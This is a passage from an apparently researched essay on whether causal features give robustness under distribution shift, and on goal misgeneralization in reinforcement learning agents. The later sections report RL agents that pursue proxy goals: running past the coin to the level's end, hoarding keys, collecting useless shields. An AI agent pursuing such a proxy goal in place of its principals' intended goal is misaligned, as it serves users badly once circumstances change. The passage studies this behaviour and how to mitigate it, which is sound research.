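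Machlanski and colleagues also criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking that features were stable before putting them in the causal set. Such a check would have made the experiment less informative, because Nastl and Hardt wanted to know whether causal features are stable in practice, and admitting only stable features would have guaranteed that they were.

Machlanski and colleagues back up their account with a simulation in which the ranking does flip. They generate the outcome as

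*y* = *ax* + *s*(**b** · **r**) + noise,

where *x* is the causal feature, **r** is a group of features they call non-causal, and *s* controls concept shift. In training, *s* is 1. In one test it stays at 1, and in the other it becomes −1, so that every relationship between **r** and the outcome reverses.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate if the features are independent with mean zero, the noise has variance 1 and there is plenty of training data. Let *V* be the variance of **b** · **r**. Before the reversal, the all-feature predictor has an average squared error of 1, and the causal predictor, which ignores **r**, has an error of 1 + *V*. After the reversal, the all-feature predictor adds **b** · **r** where it should subtract it, so its error rises to 1 + 4*V*, while the causal predictor's stays at 1 + *V*. If *V* is 1, the all-feature predictor's error goes from half the causal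 predictor's to two and a half times as much. After a milder change, the all-feature predictor can still have the lower error.

The simulation shows that ignoring a feature helps when its relationship with the outcome reverses. It doesn't show that causes are the features with stable relationships, because the equation would be the same if **r** contained causes whose effects differ between places and *x* were a reliable symptom. In that case, the predictor restricted to causes would fail. Only tests on real data can show which case is more realistic, and the ASSISTments result is a small piece of evidence for the one where causes are less stable.

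### Could these benchmarks have shown a causal advantage?

A broader objection is to the benchmarks themselves. When researchers test many models, those with higher accuracy in the training domain usually have higher accuracy in the new domain too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this pattern is often evidence of a bad test, though some have taken it as evidence that harmful correlates are rare in practice. If a correlate is just as helpful in the new domain, a model that relies on it will do well, and the test can't distinguish it from one that has learned something more dependable.

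Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift exposes reliance on unstable correlates, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, explains intuitively that the non-causal correlations must reverse in the new domain or become much weaker relative to the noise. When Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets, most still showed accuracy on the line. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt the usual correlations.

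Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can score well on other hospitals' images as long as those patients have tubes too. It will fail on patients whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed yet, who need the model most.

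Averages can hide such failures even when the test data contain them. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched each test set for examples on which the models with better training-domain accuracy did worse. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between training-domain and test accuracy was 0.86 over the whole test set but −0.60 over a selected 55,000 of the 71,433 images. About half the test set in a dataset of online comments showed a similar pattern. In PACS, the largest such subset was only 250 of 3,929 images.

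A search for awkward examples will tend to find some, so it matters that the researchers measured these correlations on models not used in the search. The pattern held even when those models had a different kind of architecture. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the selected images are not just difficult ones. The study doesn't show that a causal predictor would have done better on the selected images, because the researchers did not train one.

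It is less certain how far this objection applies to Nastl and Hardt's tabular tasks. Most of them come from TableShift, where Gardner and colleagues also found that accuracy in the two domains rises together. However, their trend pools 15 tasks, and some of it must arise because an easy task tends to be easy in both domains. The audit by Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues covered datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, not TableShift. Gardner and colleagues chose tasks where standard models were significantly less accurate after the shift, but a model can lose accuracy for many reasons without any correlate reversing.

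Benchmarks that meet the proposed conditions would be good for comparing methods meant to ignore unstable correlates, but building only these would also have a drawback. If researchers choose datasets because the correlates fail there, and causal predictors do better on them, that doesn't show how often correlates fail where people use predictors. Nastl and Hardt's question was closer to how often that happens, and their sample of tasks, though not random, is better suited to answering it.

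Nastl and Hardt say the assumptions of causal theory are unlikely to hold in tabular data of this kind, but they do not think they have refuted the theory. They say the burden of proof is now on proponents of causal methods to provide real datasets where the methods succeed, and they mention some candidates. One is a causally motivated training method from *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2024), which did better than competing methods on average and in the worst domain, on both partly synthetic and real data.

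Another candidate is a study of hospital records. Models trained on data from 2001 and 2002 became much less accurate after the hospital's information system changed in 2008, but they lost little accuracy when researchers first grouped the raw measurements into clinical concepts. Nastl and Hardt suggest that this could support causal modelling if the concepts reflect causal relationships. But the result may only show that a model needs to recognise a measurement when its name changes.

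### Three readings of the result

The evidence so far fits three explanations, which have different consequences for the robustness premise, and more than one may be true.

**Wrong or missing causes.** Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that they may have misclassified some features and that their strict rule can exclude real causes. Their checks make it unlikely that a single bad label explains the result, since many of the random subsets would leave out a feature that did a lot of harm, as they did the skill feature. But no subset can include a cause that the data never recorded. If missing causes explain the result, the robustness premise has not been tested fairly, because no predictor used the full set of causes. In that case, the difficulty is identifying all the causes. Experts with decades of medical research to draw on could not assemble a complete set for diabetes from 25 columns, and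 a learner trying to work out what people want would usually have less to go on.

**Mild shifts.** The theoretical case for causal predictors is about the worst case. In the notation that Nastl and Hardt use, it is

θ<sub>causal</sub> = argmin<sub>θ</sub> sup<sub>Q</sub> E<sub>Q</sub>[ℓ(Y, f<sub>θ</sub>(X))],

where ℓ is the prediction error and Q ranges over every distribution that interventions on the inputs could produce, however extreme. The causal predictor has the smallest maximum error over all of these. Another predictor can be much better in any particular new domain, and Nastl and Hardt's own simulations confirm that causal features come out ahead only after a strong shift.

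They also give a simple reason why using all features might work best in ordinary cases. If there is only covariate shift, the best possible predictor for the old domain is also the best for the new one, and leaving out features can only make it worse. "Mild" here refers to the relationships between the features and the outcome, so a mild shift can still reduce accuracy a lot, for instance because the new domain contains more of the difficult cases.

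Nastl and Hardt discuss a harsher shift in an example about pneumonia. Researchers used records from 78 hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients were at low enough risk of dying to stay at home. Patients with asthma had a lower risk than others because hospitals sent them to intensive care and treated them aggressively. A predictor that assigns lower risk to patients with asthma would be accurate in any other hospital with the same policy. But if doctors used it to decide whom to send home, they would deny patients with asthma the treatment that had lowered their risk.

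If mild shifts explain the result, the robustness premise holds up fairly well where the causal proposal needs it. The proposal needs it when the proxy goal and the intended goal diverge, and by then the correlate behind the proxy goal has failed by definition. The premise would still lack positive evidence from real data, and it would give developers little reason to accept lower accuracy in everyday use.

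**Causal relationships can differ between places.** Nastl and Hardt note that many social scientists never expected causal relationships to be universal. Smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but they helped much less in California. The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright has argued that causal regularities often have a narrower scope than people assume. Such differences between places would explain the large concept shifts that Machlanski and colleagues found in causal features as well as their own explanation does.

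This possibility is the most damaging to the robustness premise, because even a learner that correctly identified every recorded cause could fail in a new domain. A defender of causal modelling could reply that class size works differently in California for a reason, perhaps a shortage of good teachers, and that a model including this reason would be stable again. That is probably right in principle, but the learner would then need to know what each effect depends on as well as what the causes are, and it can't learn this from training data in which those conditions never varied.

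The threat to an agent's goal depends on where the goal comes from. In the coin game, the designers wrote the rule that links the coin to the reward, and it is the same in every level. No such rule determines what makes Alice happy with an evening out. If her reasons change with her circumstances, an assistant that correctly learned the causes of her approval before the pandemic may have to learn them again.

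## How large a shift must be before causal features win

If mild shifts explain why all-feature predictors won in all 16 of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, causal features should win once the shift is large enough. In simple models, we can calculate how large it must be. The required size depends on what shifts, and for some kinds of shift causal features never win.

### What the worst-case guarantee promises

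Because the causal predictor has the smallest maximum error under interventions on the inputs, its error in any one new domain has a bound:

E<sub>new</sub>[ℓ(Y, f<sub>causal</sub>(X))] ≤ min<sub>θ</sub> sup<sub>Q</sub> E<sub>Q</sub>[ℓ(Y, f<sub>θ</sub>(X))].

As before, Q ranges over every distribution that such interventions, however large, could produce. The bound holds only if the inputs include all the direct causes of the outcome, the mechanism producing the outcome is the same in the new domain, and the domains differ only through interventions on the inputs.

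Under these conditions, the causal predictor's error comes only from the noise in the outcome, which interventions on the inputs do not change. If a predictor also relies on an effect of the outcome, an intervention that shifts that effect far enough can make the predictor's error arbitrarily large. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) notes that the economist Trygve Haavelmo made the basic point in 1943.

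The bound does not guarantee the best accuracy in the domain a developer encounters. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) point out that in the training domain, ordinary least squares (the linear form of ERM) is always at least as accurate as a linear causal predictor, and can be much more accurate. They add that real shifts are seldom arbitrarily large, so protecting against every possible shift is usually too cautious.

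The condition that the inputs include all the causes is also easy to underrate. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (Salaudeen and Koyejo, 2022) shows that a predictor using only some of the causes can look stable in every training domain and still fail when a missing cause shifts.

An example from Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, shows how badly this can go. A simplified disease has two causes and two symptoms. The outcome is the sum of the causes plus noise, each symptom is the outcome plus noise, and all the noise has variance 1. In the new domain, both causes and one of the symptoms shift by an amount *t*. The squared errors are then:

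| Inputs | Squared error in the new domain |
|---|---|
| Both causes and both symptoms | 1/3 + *t*²/9 |
| Both causes | 1 |
| Both causes and the symptom that did not shift | 1/2 |
| One cause | 2 + *t*² |

The causal predictor beats the all-feature predictor once *t* exceeds about 2.4 if it uses both causes, but it loses at every shift size if it uses only one. Kostin and colleagues note that invariant causal prediction will select only one cause if the training domains differ only in that cause.

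### A worked crossover

In that example the symptom shifts by a fixed amount. A correlate can also weaken or reverse, which is closer to what happens when a proxy goal fails. Let *X* be a risk factor with mean 0 and variance 1, let disease severity be *Y* = *X* + noise, and let a symptom be *S* = *sY* + noise, where both noises have variance 1. Here *s* is how strongly the disease produces the symptom, and in training *s* = 1.

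The causal predictor's estimate is *X*, and its squared error is 1 for every *s*. The all-feature predictor learns to estimate (*X* + *S*)/2, because in training the risk factor and the symptom are equally noisy clues to *Y*. Its error in a new domain is

(1 − *s*)²/4 + (1 − *s*/2)² + 1/4.

The last column of the table gives the lowest error possible for someone who knew the new value of *s*.

| *s* in the new domain | Causal predictor | All-feature predictor | Best possible |
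|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 0.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 0.50 |

As *s* falls, the causal predictor wins only below about 0.38. By then the symptom has lost more than 60 percent of its strength, and its correlation with the disease has dropped from 0.82 to 0.48. If *s* rises instead, the all-feature predictor keeps its advantage until *s* reaches about 2.6. At *s* = −1, the symptom is as informative as it was in training, but its correlation with the disease is reversed, so the all-feature predictor uses it with the wrong sign.

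The crossover also depends on how much the causes explain. If the noise in the outcome has variance 10 instead of 1, an all-feature predictor trained on such data relies much more on the symptom, but the causal predictor is so inaccurate that it doesn't win until *s* falls below 0.09. With a noise variance of 0.1, the causal predictor wins once *s* falls below 0.56. This may partly explain the result on real data. In seven of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, the strict causal features explained so little that models using them gave essentially everyone the same answer. Other features would have had to become almost useless, or misleading, before causal features like these could win.

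A developer who expects to use a predictor in many new domains will also care how often the symptom fails. Suppose *s* stays at 1 in some domains and falls to 0 in the rest, where the symptom fails. Ignoring the symptom then reduces the average error only if it fails in more than half the domains. If *s* falls to −1 instead of 0, the threshold drops to one domain in six.

### Large shifts of the wrong kind

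If only the risk factor *X* shifts, the all-feature predictor's error stays at 0.5 however far *X* moves, and the causal predictor never beats it. Nastl and Hardt simulated shifts in the outcome, a cause, an effect, a spurious feature, or a hidden confounder of one of these features, in steps from 0 to 10 times the standard deviation of the noise. Using all features gave the best accuracy in every case except after a strong shift that affected only the effects of the outcome.

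Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe a case in which a predictor that multiplies the input by its true causal effect has a larger error than ordinary least squares, whatever the size of the shift. A hidden confounder influences both the input and the outcome, and the confounder itself shifts. The causal effect is how much the outcome would change if someone changed the input. But here nobody has changed it, and a high input is partly a sign that the confounder is high, which least squares takes into account.

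Causal features win only if a shift breaks the correlation between non-causal features and the outcome without changing the mechanism that produces the outcome. Large shifts in the real world may change both. For example, the pandemic changed where Alice wanted to meet her friends, but it may also have changed how much she wanted to see them.

### Tests that break the correlate on purpose

In the coloured digits test, researchers deliberately reverse the correlation between colour and label. A model that follows colour alone is right as often as colour matches the label. A model that uses shape and is right 69 percent of the time, as REx was in one version of the test, will overtake it once the match falls below 69 percent. In a common version, colour matches the label in 80 to 90 percent of the training images but only 10 percent of the test images. Because 10 percent is far below 69 percent,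 any method that ignores colour should easily outperform one that follows it.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, tested five methods on this version. They argue that different causal structures require different kinds of invariance. IRM requires the same classifier to be best in every domain, which they consider the wrong condition here because the label causes the colour. They think images with the same label should instead have the same distribution of representations in every domain. CIRCE enforces that condition, and their own method, SaCRL, is meant to infer from the data which condition applies.

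| Method | Accuracy with colour reversed | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.2% | 11.3 |
| REx | 24.3% | 12.8 |
| IRM | 21.3% | 13.2 |
| CIRCE | 10.3% | 0.5 |
| SaCRL | 45.2% | 10.0 |

IRM did worse than ERM, which Behnam and Wang attribute to IRM enforcing the wrong invariance. The results don't support this explanation very well. IRM trailed ERM by only about half a standard deviation, and CIRCE, which enforces the condition they consider right, scored about what a model would get by following colour alone. The explanation is also weak in theory, because only the colouring differs between the domains, so a representation that recorded only shape would satisfy both conditions. IRM's condition therefore did not penalise keeping the shape.

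Even SaCRL was less accurate than a coin toss, although Behnam and Wang used labels from the test domain to choose how strongly to enforce invariance. A model that used only shape would do far better than any of the five methods. Causal features therefore have an advantage in this test, but none of the methods achieved it, so their failure is evidence about the identification premise rather than the robustness premise.

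Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) did something similar with hospital records in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, predicting which of about 30,000 intensive care patients would die in hospital. They trained models on three US regions and tested them on the South. To create a misleading correlate, they gave the models an extra input, a copy of the true outcome with some answers flipped. In the South, they flipped 90 percent of them. The table gives the chance that a model assigned a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, so random guessing would score 0.5.

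| Answers flipped in training, on average | ERM | IRM | Best of seven specialised methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 30% | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Without the extra input, ERM scored 0.88. The specialised methods helped significantly only when the false clue was extremely reliable in training, and even then they did worse than random guessing. Choosing each model's settings on an intermediate domain helped more. When Zhang and colleagues did this with a further group of patients, for whom half the answers were flipped, ERM's score in the most extreme case rose from 0.31 to 0.68 and IRM's rose to 0.73.

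They also tested the opposite situation, without the false clue. The South was then hardly a new domain, because models trained elsewhere predicted deaths there as well as models trained on southern patients. Enforcing invariance more strongly in this case reduced accuracy, as you would expect from the worked example when *s* stays close to 1.

### Preparing for a shift of limited size

A developer does not have to choose between ignoring shifts and preparing for infinitely large ones. Anchor regression, the method that Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose, provides a range of options in between. It requires a variable, the anchor, that records where each training example came from, such as the hospital or the experimental batch. When the anchor is a set of groups, the method splits each prediction error into the average error for that group and whatever remains. It then minimises

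E[(remaining error)²] + γ × E[(group's average error)²].

With γ = 1, anchor regression is ordinary least squares. A larger γ penalises a predictor that is systematically too high for one hospital and too low for another. If the anchor influences the outcome only through the inputs and is unconnected to the hidden confounders, the solution approaches the causal one as γ grows. *Distributional Anchor Regression* explains that if the anchor influences the confounders, the method still works but no longer reveals the causal effect.

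According to the main theorem, the penalised error in a linear model equals the worst error over all shifts that resemble the differences between the training groups but are up to √γ times as large. Setting γ to 5 therefore prepares the predictor for shifts a little over twice as large as those in the training data.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues illustrate this with an input that depends on the anchor and a hidden confounder. The input raises the outcome by 1 per unit, and the confounder also raises it. Least squares gives the input a weight of 1.67 because it mixes the two influences, while anchor regression with γ = 5 gives it a weight of 1.29. In training, the anchor shifts the input by 1 in either direction. The squared errors for other shifts follow from their equations:

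| Shift in the input | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 5 | Causal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.0 |

The causal weight begins to outperform least squares when the shift is twice as large as in training, but it does not outperform anchor regression until the shift is about 3.5 times as large. For moderate shifts, anchor regression, which is a compromise between the other two, outperforms both.

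Anchor regression is limited as a way to keep a goal intact because someone has to guess the size of the shift in advance, and the guarantee covers only the directions in which the training domains already differed. Suppose that in Kostin and colleagues' disease example, the training domains differ in one cause but the symptoms behave identically in all of them. The predictor that uses all features then looks perfectly stable. Kostin and colleagues observe that IRM and REx would return it, even though its error grows without limit as the symptoms shift.

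### When a few labelled examples help

A developer can sometimes get a few labelled examples from the new domain. Kostin and colleagues worked out, for linear regression, when partial causal knowledge makes these examples more useful. The developer starts with several candidate sets of features, any of which might be stable, and trains one predictor on each using plentiful data from the old domain. The developer then uses the new examples to help choose among the candidates.

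If two candidates' errors in the new domain differ by a margin Δ, about 1/Δ labelled examples are enough to match the better one, provided that it is close to the best possible linear predictor. The developer also needs a minimum number of examples, which grows with the number of features but not with the accuracy required. With more candidates, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

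Picking the candidate with the lowest error on the new examples may require about 1/Δ² of them. For a margin of 0.01, ignoring constants, this is 10,000 examples instead of 100. The more efficient procedure first discards any candidate that is clearly worse than a predictor trained only on the new examples. If no candidate survives, it uses that predictor. Otherwise, it repeatedly combines the survivors and rejects those that differ too much from the combination.

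Kostin and colleagues also prove that if the number of new examples is below a certain constant divided by Δ, no algorithm can reliably exploit the candidates, even with unlimited data from the old domain. With so few examples, for any algorithm there are domains in which it has a fixed chance of an excess error of at least Δ/8.

The limit is less serious than it sounds because a small margin also means that the wrong choice is only slightly worse than the right one. In the disease example, the predictor that uses all features is better than the one that uses both causes and the stable symptom by about 0.06 when the shift is 1, but worse by about 0.83 when the shift is 3. A developer therefore needs roughly a fifteenth as many examples to detect the difference at the larger shift. In simulations with only four labelled examples, the procedure did well after small and large shifts but made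 serious mistakes after medium ones. With eight examples, those mistakes were much smaller.

Causal knowledge helps here by shortening the list of candidates, but the best candidate need not be the set of causes. In the disease example, the error is 1 using the causes alone and 1/2 using the causes together with the stable symptom. The method can also work with almost no causal knowledge. In a dataset on gene activity, invariant causal prediction accepted no set of features, so Kostin and colleagues used all 512 possible sets as candidates.

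### When domains share a best classifier

Under covariate shift alone, the best predictor for the old domain is also the best for the new one. Nastl and Hardt remark more broadly that if every domain is a positive reweighting of every other, meaning that the same cases occur with different frequencies, the classifier with the fewest errors in one domain also has the fewest in the others. Standard methods often come close to that classifier on tables with few features, so they recommend approximating it as well as possible with every feature.

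The remark needs a condition that Nastl and Hardt leave out. Suppose a new domain multiplies the frequency of each combination of inputs *x* and outcome *y* by a weight *w*(*x*, *y*). The probability of a positive outcome becomes

P<sub>new</sub>(1 | *x*) = *w*(*x*, 1) P(1 | *x*) / [*w*(*x*, 1) P(1 | *x*) + *w*(*x*, 0) P(0 | *x*)].

If the weights depend only on the inputs, as in ordinary covariate shift, they cancel and the probability stays the same. The remark is also true if the inputs determine the outcome, since no positive weight can then change the answer. Otherwise it can be false. For example, suppose 40 percent of patients with certain symptoms have a disease. If the new domain doubles the weight of everyone with the disease, that share rises to 57 percent, and the best prediction for a patient with those symptoms changes from no disease to disease.

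The worked example is more extreme. Its noise makes every combination of values possible for every *s*, so all its domains are positive reweightings of one another. Yet the best predictor of whether *Y* is positive is the sign of *X* + *S* when *s* = 1 and the sign of *X* − *S* when *s* = −1.

A weaker version of the remark is probably true of many real tasks. A yes-or-no classifier remains optimal after a shift as long as no probability crosses 50 percent. In the two invented towns, the share of people with hypertension who had diabetes was 29 percent in one and 43 percent in the other, but the best guess for each of them was "no" in both. Measuring accuracy can therefore miss considerable concept shift, which would favour all-feature predictors in tests like Nastl and Hardt's. An agent that weighs probabilities against how bad each mistake would be would be more sensitive to the same change.

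### What the crossover implies for goals

In the worked example, situations where a proxy goal and the intended goal require different actions correspond to values of *s* near zero or below. When the coin is placed randomly, its position is unrelated to the end of the level, so *s* is about 0. A partner who visits the spheres in the wrong order is more like *s* = −1.

A test at *s* = 0.75 ranks the two predictors in the opposite order from a test at *s* = −1. If the shifts in the 16 tasks were mild in this sense, their results are weak evidence about which features would be a good basis for a goal. Average accuracy is similarly weak evidence, even across harsher domains. Salaudeen and Koyejo report that their causally motivated method was only competitive with others in average accuracy but did better in the worst domain.

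An agent pursuing a goal can also lose less by ignoring a correlate than a predictor does. In the disease example, the symptom adds information about *Y* beyond what the risk factor provides, so a predictor that ignores it is less accurate in training. In the coin game, the coin is visible and completely determines the reward. An agent that ignored the end of the level would lose nothing in training, so there would be no crossover. The difficulty there is identifying the coin as the goal, because it is always at the end of the level in training. Alice's preferences are probably somewhere in between, because no assistant can observe all her reasons, and one that ignored every mere correlate of her approval would make worse bookings on an ordinary day.

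This argument for causal goals is seriously limited because nobody knows in advance which correlations will stop holding. Kostin and colleagues point out that without knowledge of the causal graph and of what will shift, no amount of data from the old domain can establish that a set of features will remain stable in the new one. A designer who keeps every correlate risks a proxy goal, but removing them all would also discard the stable symptoms. Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest using background knowledge to protect against shifts in the inputs most likely to change. That is sensible when the change is foreseeable, as when hospitals buy new equipment, but few designers of a booking assistant would have anticipated a pandemic.

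Labelled examples from the new domain would help, and the largest failures need the fewest examples to detect. For an agent, though, a labelled example means that a person answers a question or corrects a mistake after circumstances have changed. This works well if the mistake is an unwanted restaurant booking, but much less well if the agent's first few actions do lasting damage or prevent further correction.

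Whether to ignore a correlate therefore depends partly on how much harm a reversal would do. In the worked example, ignoring the correlate reduces average error if the correlate reverses in more than one domain in six. If the extra harm from a reversal were a hundred times greater and nothing else changed, ignoring it would be worthwhile if the chance of reversal exceeded about one in 500. A cautious designer could reasonably choose causal features for an agent's goal even if they had done worse on every test of average accuracy, but would still have to find out which features are causal.

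## Reinforcement learning agents that pursue the wrong goal

Unlike a predictor, an agent affects what it sees next, so one mistake can lead to a situation its training didn't cover, where it is more likely to make another. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of entering such a situation at each step, it has a 78 percent chance of avoiding them for 25 steps, but only a 13 percent chance for 200. Agents that copy an expert have the same problem.

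The definition of a causal feature also needs adjusting for an agent's goal. The outcome that matters is the intended reward, so a causal feature is one whose change would alter that reward. (An agent might instead pursue the reward signal itself, which is a separate problem.) In the coin game, the coin is a causal feature because if only the coin is moved, the old route may no longer earn anything. The end wall is only a correlate, because touching the coin would still earn 10 points if the wall were removed.

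The monsters and lava pits in the game are causal features too, because they can kill the agent before it reaches the coin. An agent restricted to causal features would still have to learn that it should reach the coin and avoid the monsters.

### What the coin experiments measured

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 randomly generated levels, always with the coin against the wall at the right end. In the test, they put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

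An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so the researchers also calculated how often such an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their trained agent missed the coin less often than that, which might mean the coin had some influence on it. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

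When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much better at collecting it in the test, and more randomization helped further. In Shah and colleagues' version, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level after training with the coin's position varied only within the last fifth of each level.

Langosco and colleagues also investigated what the original agent had learned. The training method uses an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. On 950 game images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The actor kept moving right through the wall all 114 times it reached it, whereas an actor heading for the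 wall should have stopped there or gone back.

The actor's proxy goal was therefore to go right, while the critic assigned the highest value to being next to the wall. This makes it harder to fix the agent by removing correlates from its inputs. A designer could hide the wall, but "go right" is a pattern of action that corresponds to no single input.

### When the proxy is a cause

The coin game fits the separation premise well because the wall has no effect on the reward. Another of Langosco and colleagues' games does not fit it, because keys do affect the reward. The agent explores a maze containing keys and locked chests, and it earns a reward only by opening a chest, which uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening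 the last chest.

Keys cause reward because the agent needs one to open a chest. A method that kept causes and discarded correlates would therefore keep keys as a predictor of reward, and the agent could still learn to hoard them. To avoid this, the agent would have to learn that an extra key is useful only if there is a chest left to open.

In a game by Shah and colleagues, the agent's own actions make its proxy useless. The agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it without a shield. If it has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present and shields were worth collecting. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless, but it kept collecting them and gathered fewer apples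 than an agent trained on long episodes.

The map and the rules had stayed the same. The effect of a shield depends on whether there are monsters, much as the effect of smaller classes seems to depend on the place. Shah and colleagues point out that the training data contained enough information to identify the intended goal, since the agent earned points for apples and never for shields. But an agent that always preferred shields lost little in a short episode. Training on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, solved the problem.

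Sometimes the training data don't contain enough information to identify the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The rewarded object in training had always been both yellow and a line, so the agent had no evidence of whether colour or shape mattered.

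Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such choices more systematically. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes and tested each on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour, the opposite of what happened with the yellow line. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. When Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would favour in about 90 percent of the remaining pairs.

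Most of the agents had trained first on one object and then on another. After the second stage, they still valued features of the first object, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise did. A developer who lets an agent learn a proxy first therefore can't assume that teaching it the causal feature later will replace the proxy.

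### How little a wrong goal can cost in training

A short calculation shows why training may leave a proxy goal in place. Let *p* be the share of training levels in which the coin and the wall are in different places, and let *m* be the share of those levels in which an agent heading for the wall misses the coin. If an agent that seeks the coin always gets it, the wall-seeker loses a fraction of the available reward equal to

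return gap = *p* × *m*.

With *p* = 0.02 and *m* = 0.5, the gap is 0.01, or an average of 0.1 points per level when the coin is worth 10. If *p* is zero, the gap is also zero, and the agent gets no extra reward for preferring the coin.

A value of about 0.5 for *m* is realistic. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a policy in *CoinRun* that moved or jumped to the right regardless of what was on the screen. It collected randomly placed coins in 55.5 percent of levels and missed them in about 45 percent.

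*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* includes a theorem about this weak pressure. Training never finds an exactly optimal policy, so suppose it can end with any policy whose average reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best. If *p* is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly can meet this standard. The theorem shows only that training could produce such a policy. Whether it does depends on the algorithm and on which goal is easier to learn.

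The share of training levels that must distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one varies between experiments. In the coin game, 2 percent was enough to greatly reduce the problem, even though the return gap was only about 0.01. In the minimax regret experiments, a simulated mouse was trained to find cheese that was usually in one corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse pursued the wrong goal unless the cheese was elsewhere in around 10 percent of levels. The version of the keys game in these experiments had a similar threshold. When the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating the two in 1 percent of levels was enough.

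### Learning several possible goals

One remedy is for the agent to keep more than one hypothesis about its goal and look for situations that distinguish them. Armstrong and colleagues tried this in the coin game with a proprietary algorithm called ACE. They first trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right, recording which situations earned a reward. The agent then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins. It received no rewards on these levels but recorded images from the first 50 steps of each.

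ACE compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and the other for getting the coin. A cautious version of the agent maximized the average of the two. In another version, a person looked at two images, one that scored highly under each candidate, and chose the one that showed the intended goal. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps in the new levels, using the reward function that matched the chosen image.

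| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple policy of going right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent's small advantage over the simple policy probably came from avoiding monsters and pits, since it still ran past visible coins. The ACE agent sometimes turned back for a coin, so its improvement seems to involve the goal, but it still missed the coin in 28 percent of levels. Because the algorithm is proprietary, outsiders can't easily check how it produced just two sensible hypotheses.

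Although no one told ACE in advance that the coin was the cause, the researchers gave it images from levels where the coin was not at the end, and a person then identified the intended goal. One choice was enough because there were only two candidates. An assistant trying to work out why Alice likes certain evenings out would have many more candidates, and some might differ only in situations it had not yet seen.

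### Feedback from a language model

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model in place of the human. Their agent was a mouse trained to find cheese in or near the upper right corner of a maze. They paused training two-thirds of the way through and gave GPT-4 Turbo text descriptions of 300 of the mouse's attempts. They told it that the mouse was supposed to reach the cheese and asked how this goal might fail to generalize.

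GPT-4 pointed out in 80 percent of queries that the mouse might have learned the cheese's location. The researchers then created mazes with cheese in random places and ran the mouse in them without training it there. GPT-4 judged which attempt in each pair was better, and the researchers trained a reward model on its judgments. Finally, the mouse resumed training in the original mazes, with the reward model replacing the game's reward.

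The researchers tested ten sizes of the region in which the cheese could appear during training. The new reward improved performance with randomly placed cheese for seven sizes and made no difference for the other three. It helped most at an intermediate size. The reward didn't help when the cheese was always in exactly the same place during training, because nothing the mouse experienced in the original mazes distinguished the cheese from its location.

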